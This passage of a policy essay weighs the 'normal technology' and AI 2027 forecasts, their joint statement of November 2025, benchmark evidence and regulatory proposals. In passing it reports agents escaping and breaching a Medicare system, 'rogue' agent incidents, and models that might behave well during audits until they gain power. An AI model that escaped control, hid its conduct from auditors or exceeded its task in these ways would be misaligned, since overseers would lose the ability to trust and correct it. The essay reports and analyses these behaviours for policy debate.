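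Even a complete record would do little to show which camp's forecast is right, because both expect small incidents before large ones. Suppose an early, fairly harmless escape had a 90 percent chance under the normal technology view and an 80 percent chance under the safety view. After such an escape, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should raise the probability of the normal technology view only to 53 percent. The incidents are stronger evidence against a forecast in which the first sign of trouble is a disaster, but the *AI 2027* team doesn't predict that. It writes that its model has no discontinuities and compares rapid progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

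The speed at which the potential damage grows matters for policy. If the worst damage an escaped agent could do started at $1 million and kept doubling, it would pass $1 billion after ten doublings. Governments would have 40 months to respond if each doubling took four months, but only ten if each took one month. California gave its officials about 15 months just to write the rules for designating AI auditors under SB 813. The damage would grow continuously in both cases, but only the slower one would leave time for ordinary lawmaking.

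Narayanan and Kapoor call it an open question whether the public reaction to the escapes will change how companies behave, and they treat the answer as a test of how useful their framework is. In September, OpenAI reported six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior and announced a new system for disclosing them, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. OpenAI also said development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

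There is less sign that companies have slowed down. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out by November 19. He also described OpenAI's promised embedded evaluators as only "somewhat embedded". A company can improve its safeguards and keep releasing models, so new releases don't prove that companies are still careless. More relevant evidence would be a company stopping a test after an alert like the one in June, but outsiders would normally hear about that only if the company told them.

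## How far the agreement reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team both want outside auditors to examine AI companies. An agreement like this can have four depths:

- Measure: both sides want a policy of this general kind, such as mandatory audits.
- Design: they agree on the details, such as whether auditors examine a model during its training and who can read the results.
- Priority: they would make similar sacrifices for it. One side might give up mandatory audits in return for more money for hospital security, while the other would refuse.
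- Evidence: they agree on which findings should make a government strengthen the policy or drop it. If auditors found nothing alarming for five years, one side might want to relax the rules, while the other might suspect that the models had learned to behave well during audits.

Agreement on the measure can be enough to get a bill introduced. But that agreement may not last if something unexpected happens, because people who never discussed the evidence can draw opposite conclusions from the same event.

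### How the joint statement came about

The joint statement of November 2025 grew out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Kapoor attended with Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher, and Thomas Larsen, a coauthor of *AI 2027*. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none, according to the notes in Asterisk. Carlini then wrote a first draft from conversations with both sides. Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

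This history makes the statement more credible, because people looking for disagreement have little reason to overlook it. But they looked for disagreement about the next few years, where the two forecasts overlap most. They say they still disagree "wildly" about the long term.

The statement makes eleven points, which fall into three groups:

- Five forecasts. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. AI will soon "saturate" most existing benchmarks, matching or beating human experts on them. It may still fail at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
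- Two points about safety. Alignment is unsolved, so nobody should treat it as the last or only defense. Today's AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
- Four points about policy. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial. Governments need the expertise to follow the industry. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

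Each side concedes something in the forecasts. The *AI 2027* team accepts that automating part of a job, including AI research, will at first move the bottleneck to another part. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this reasoning would fail for a system that can take over each new task and do it as well as the best people can. The *AI 2027* team qualifies its concession in a footnote, saying that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives if it takes a long time to go from matching top people at many jobs to matching them at nearly all.

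### The forecasts after a year

The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought the same of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, perhaps including its third version. Calling something "possible" is rarely wrong, but progress has been fast enough that the forecast now looks cautious.

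When the third version of the test came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 percent, while people could solve all of it. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The forecast was about a single system that needed no tuning for each test, so the lower score is the safer comparison. By that measure AI had not saturated the test, but it had closed most of the gap with people in six months.

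SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, shows why a high score can be hard to interpret. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (82 problems, or about a sixth of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could gain points by remembering answers.

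Both sides expected AI to do better on benchmarks than in practical use, but they disagree about how large the gap is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, whatever the benchmarks show. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses will do better on a multiple-choice medical exam than one that admits uncertainty, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure. *AI 2027*, by contrast, treats some benchmarks, particularly RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

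None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website as reliably as a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't book London by mistake and then claim to have booked Paris. A survey by Kapoor and colleagues gives this forecast some support. It found that the tasks agents can manage by looking at a screen are 10 to 100 times shorter than those they can manage in text. At that ratio, an agent that could do ten hours of programming might handle six minutes to an hour of clicking through websites.

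Both camps also forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but this forecast looks weaker. *AI is not normal technology* cites OpenAI's 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. A proof is not a whole research program, and people had already posed the question. Still, both camps may have underestimated AI in fields where a computer or an expert can check the answer.

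### How deep the agreement goes

The table applies the four depths to the measures in the statement. The priorities come partly from what each side has written elsewhere.

| Measure both sides support | Agreement on design | Agreement on priority | Agreement on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Good: they name the same research areas | Weak: Narayanan and Kapoor would spend the next dollar on control | Weak: no agreed test of whether control is failing |
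| Keeping today's AI out of critical systems | Partial: they list only extreme cases | Good | Weak: they differ on what would justify trusting AI |
| Transparency and audits | Partial: they want audits during and after training, but say little about what happens next | Good | None stated |
| Expertise in government | Partial: they name tasks but no agency | Good | None stated |
| Spreading AI through the economy | Partial: they reject adopting it everywhere as fast as possible | Weak: it is central only for Narayanan and Kapoor | None stated |
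| Watching for a secret intelligence explosion | Partial: they want faster disclosure, but set no threshold | Weak: it is most urgent for the *AI 2027* team | None stated |

The rule about critical systems is the most restrictive measure both sides agree on, and their agreement depends on the present state of AI. Their examples of critical systems include nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies and government decisions. In a footnote, *AI 2027* adds that it might make sense to give AI important responsibilities once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled, which it considers a long way off.

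Suppose an AI system has run a small town's traffic lights for two years without an accident, and a large city wants to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organizations to extend trust gradually, would count that record as a good reason to let the city try. *AI 2027* would treat the record as less reassuring, because a misaligned system might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. More years of good behavior would not settle the disagreement, so the two sides would need a different kind of test, such as examining how the system reaches its decisions.

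The agreement about an intelligence explosion is even less complete. If a government learned that one company's research had suddenly become five times faster, all five authors would want the public to know, but they do not say what the government should do next. Someone who expects superintelligence within months would probably want the government to stop the company, while Narayanan and Kapoor would ask which specific dangers had increased and whether defenses against them were ready.

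### What the statement leaves out

The camps disagree most about licensing, limits on open-weight models, and a slowdown, and the statement mentions none of these. It also omits chip export controls, liability, help for people who lose their jobs, and discrimination by AI systems.

The authors omitted these policies because they looked for actions that make sense "in any possible future world", which excludes measures that would help in one future but do harm in another. Their silence about licensing therefore doesn't show that any of them supports or opposes it.

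Lawmakers can't set these questions aside as easily, because a single bill often combines agreed and disputed measures. The statement gives an argument for the audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act, but none for or against the bill's provision for suspending a model. It also takes no position on whether a federal law should override state laws, which became a central issue when Anthropic's draft bill leaked.

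### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor write in Asterisk that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is a real concession, because many AI forecasters never say what would prove them wrong.

It has two problems. The first is that governments would learn the answer very late, when the most powerful technology in history was already in use. The second is that Narayanan and Kapoor consider strong AGI a property of a system together with its environment. They don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. Suppose a company announced in 2031 that a system it had never released could do everything the best people can. The *AI 2027* team would probably feel vindicated, but Narayanan and Kapoor could answer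 that nobody had yet shown the system worked outside the laboratory.

Self-improving AI would be an earlier warning, since the statement repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. But in their 2025 guide for AI as Normal Technology, they write that their reasoning holds even if AI improves itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. They say the core of their thesis is an account of how technology affects society, separate from any particular prediction, and call it a "very weak claim".

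The two positions are compatible if self-improvement would make the skeptics less confident without proving them wrong. But the weaker their claim is, the less useful it is to a legislator. Almost anyone can accept that a laboratory result has to pass through companies, laws and habits before it changes society. The case against licensing depends on the stronger claim that this process will take long enough for ordinary policy to work.

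*AI 2027* doesn't name a comparable event that would refute it. It considers it more likely than not that companies will automate AI research and achieve superintelligence within the next decade, and the AI Futures Project expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years of its 2025 reply. If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2035, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about the most likely outcome. The forecasters' individual estimates have also moved. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. They deserve credit for publishing the changes, but if their dates keep moving later, that would eventually count against them.

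Waiting may not settle which view is right. Suppose one view gives strong AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2035, the other gives it 10 percent, and a legislator considers the two equally likely to be right. If strong AGI arrives by then, she should raise the probability of the first view to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 percent. If it doesn't, she should lower it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31 percent. Ten years without strong AGI would favor Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the first view would still be likely enough to justify precautions.

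### A better place to look for evidence

A reader commenting under the statement asked what would happen if AI did 60 to 70 percent of the work of AI research while people still had to supply the new ideas. That question could be answered sooner. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

| Share of AI research that AI does instantly | Speed of research |
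|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times as fast |
| 70% | 3.3 times as fast |
| 90% | 10 times as fast |
| 99% | 100 times as fast |

The formula explains how the two camps can agree about the near future and disagree so much about what follows. While people still do a third of the work, they limit its overall speed. Once they do almost none of it, each further step in automation has an enormous effect, and this is when *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate dramatically.

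Narayanan and Kapoor think some AI research will remain slow however good AI becomes, because it depends on real-world data. If a fifth of the time in AI research went to waiting for such data, research could never become more than five times as fast. The dispute would then be about how large that share is and whether AI could find ways to avoid the slow steps. The same commenter suspected that it could, since the world is already full of sensors and records of how people use AI.

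Companies could measure this now by recording how much time their research projects spend on each step and which steps AI has shortened. The current evidence is mixed. The *AI 2027* team estimated that AI had been speeding up research much less than their own scenario predicted, while Amodei's September 2026 essay described a drastic acceleration. Both relied on information that outsiders can't fully check.

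### The metrics that have not appeared

At the end of the statement, the authors said they were continuing to work together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures was coming, and told readers to "stay tuned".

No such metrics seem to have appeared in the year since. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of their most important essays through August 2026, in *At a glance*, includes no joint project with the *AI 2027* team. That month, AXRP described *AI 2040* as the AI Futures Project's newest work. Both teams were still studying the future of AI, but apparently in separate projects.

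CRUX, the project whose agent published an iPhone app, is the closest thing to the promised metrics. Through CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), Kapoor and colleagues plan to test agents regularly on long real-world tasks. The 17 researchers who launched it were not all skeptics. They included Toner and several staff members of the UK AI Security Institute, but not Carlini or anyone from the *AI 2027* team. The project's first paper discusses Carlini's experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, for about $20,000.

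CRUX could give governments early warning of what agents can do, but its tests weren't designed to distinguish between the two forecasts. A joint metric would need to be something the two sides predict differently. Benchmark scores don't meet this requirement because both sides expected them to rise. How much AI speeds up AI research would be a much better metric, particularly if each side published its forecast for the next two years before anyone measured it.

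### What other skeptics recommend

Five authors can't represent everyone who doubts that superintelligence is near. Some well-known skeptics favor much more AI regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and at least one favors much less.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that large language models are too unreliable to trust. He told the US Senate in 2023 that AI systems should pass a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before wide deployment, and that an agency should be able to recall them afterwards. His 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, also calls for transparency, liability and stronger rights over personal data. He supported SB 1047.

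Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Marcus that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, but he opposed SB 1047. He argued that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave the basic technology alone, and that developers shouldn't be liable for harmful products other people build with it. He wants open models so that a few companies don't control what everyone sees and reads. He also wants to build a different kind of AI whose goals include guardrails, an approach closer to alignment than to control.

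Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, wrote the 2023 essay in Scientific American that dismissed talk of extinction as hype. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, treats predictions of doom and of paradise as the same sales pitch. They encourage people to refuse AI products that don't serve them, and they favor labor rights, data rights and disclosure of how companies build their systems.

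The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, called for a "zero-trust" policy in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It would make companies prove that their systems aren't harmful. The institute also wants firm bans on the most harmful uses, assessments that don't depend on a company's own word, and organized workers with a say in how employers use AI.

The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organization that favors technological progress, comes closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. An essay in its Breakthrough Journal accepts that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe but doubts that AI has motives of its own. It calls the idea of misalignment incoherent because people use the word both for a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and for one that disobeys its instructions. It recommends working out how each disaster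 would actually happen, and expects the remedies to be less sweeping than either people alarmed about AI or their critics suppose.

| | Disclosure and outside scrutiny | Release of new models | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Published safety practices, audits and safe harbors | Oppose licensing and cautiously promote open models | Resilience |
| Marcus | Transparency and independent oversight | Safety review before wide deployment | A new agency with the power to recall products |
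| LeCun | Rules for applications of AI | Opposes regulating the basic technology | Open models and a different kind of AI |
| Bender and Hanna | Disclosure of how companies build their systems | Encourage people to refuse products that don't serve them | Labor and data rights |
| AI Now Institute | Assessments independent of the company | Companies must show that a system isn't harmful | Limits on corporate power |
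| Breakthrough Institute | Tests that identify which safeguards products need | Less sweeping measures | Catastrophic misuse |

Marcus and LeCun have similar doubts about today's technology but reach opposite conclusions about regulating it. Marcus thinks unreliable systems are dangerous because companies will sell them anyway. LeCun worries more that rules written for an imagined superintelligence will leave a few large companies in control of AI. Knowing what someone expects AI to be able to do therefore doesn't help much in predicting which laws they will support.

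Narayanan and Kapoor disagree in principle with the AI Now Institute about who should bear the burden of proof. They place it on whoever proposes a restriction, while AI Now places it on whoever sells the system. On this question AI Now is closer to the safety advocates who want licenses, although it is much more concerned with employers and police than with an AI takeover.

Disclosure has the widest support of anything in the table, but a disclosure law would still be difficult to design. Bender and Hanna want to know where a company got its training data, which would help artists whose work the company used without permission. The *AI 2027* team wants to know how fast the company's research is progressing. A law could require both, but each group would probably consider the other's requirement a distraction.

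The Breakthrough essay's evidence also doesn't fully support its conclusion in one place. The essay states that every prominent incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits. That is a fair description of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards it uses in its products. It fits the Medicare breach less well, because that agent had been given an ordinary research task.

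### Objections from people who accept the "normal" label

Some of the criticism comes from people who like the normal technology view. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks the word "normal" rightly puts the burden of proof on people who expect AI to be unlike anything before it. But he thinks their recent essays focus too much on resilience and too little on power. In his view, AI could cause runaway harm because a few investors will profit from it, and governments should address that cause now.

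He contrasts this with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, whose main lesson he takes to be that the people currently in charge of AI shouldn't decide its future. They do recommend competition, taxes on AI companies and bargaining rights for publishers, but none of this is in the joint statement. They looked for measures that the *AI 2027* team could also accept, and so left out those that Ohm and the AI Now Institute care about most.

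Others would object to the statement's vocabulary. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that humanlike terms for software mislead lawmakers. Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it invents a court case implies that it normally perceives the truth, but it produces true and false statements alike by predicting likely words. Sinha makes a similar complaint about reports of "rogue" agents. The criticism is useful when such language hides a company's decisions. Safeguards are still needed, because software that gets into someone else's server does the same damage whatever people call it.

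*AI 2027* doesn't represent the views of all safety advocates either. Someone who wants to halt frontier development would find it hard to sign a statement that calls the spread of AI generally good. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, would see transparency and audits as only a beginning.

### The same policy for the opposite reason

*AI is not normal technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about AI but that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that a country must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their weapons, precisely because AI is not normal. It also says that the United States and its allies need to control the direction of the technology more than ever.

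She therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about strengthening defenses, and perhaps about rejecting a general slowdown. But their reasons differ, so they would respond differently to new evidence. If AI seemed to be becoming more powerful than expected, Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt their whole program, while she would be more certain that defense was urgent. They could also disagree about how to strengthen defenses. A government that wanted the West to stay in control might subsidize defenders at home and tighten export rules, while Narayanan and Kapoor want capable models to be widely available.

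Her main objection is to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI won't be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. She replies that this is nearly true by definition, since any improvement in AI also improves the team of person and machine. She offers chess as a counterexample. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of people and computers, which he said could beat the strongest computer alone. By her account, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

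Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about chess but attribute it to speed, and they expect human performance in many other fields to be near the limit of what anyone could achieve. The critic answers with an example that speed can't explain. In predicting protein structures, human methods had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90 percent.

Their argument suggests another test that both sides might accept. Researchers could give the same tasks to an AI system alone and to the same system working with an expert. If experts stopped improving the results in cybersecurity or AI research, as happened in chess, it would be harder to believe that people can supervise such systems effectively, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in human control would look better founded if experts still added a great deal. The experiment would test only part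 of human control, because supervisors may be able to stop a system even when they can't improve its results.

### Whether agreement has produced federal action

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they were "yet to see concrete federal action" even where the two camps agree, such as on transparency, auditing and safe harbors for researchers. Their best example of progress was a letter in which members of Congress urged the government to coordinate better on cyber risks.

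By early December 2026, Congress had still not enacted any of the three. The White House accord of September is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies is more concrete, but it relies on powers the agency already had and doesn't give the public regular information or protect outside researchers.

Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, a September opinion article, offered little hope of quick action because the main legislators on the issue, Sanders and Casar, were left-wing members of a party out of power. The November elections partly removed that obstacle, but the strict measures Sanders and Casar favor go far beyond what the joint statement supports.

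States have done more, but little of that is due to the statement. California enacted SB 53 before the statement appeared, and New York's legislature had already passed its first version of the RAISE Act. The two camps' agreement may have made later bills easier to defend, since a legislator can now cite experts from both sides. The agreement doesn't cover how to handle federal override of state laws, who should choose the auditors, or what should happen when a company fails an audit.
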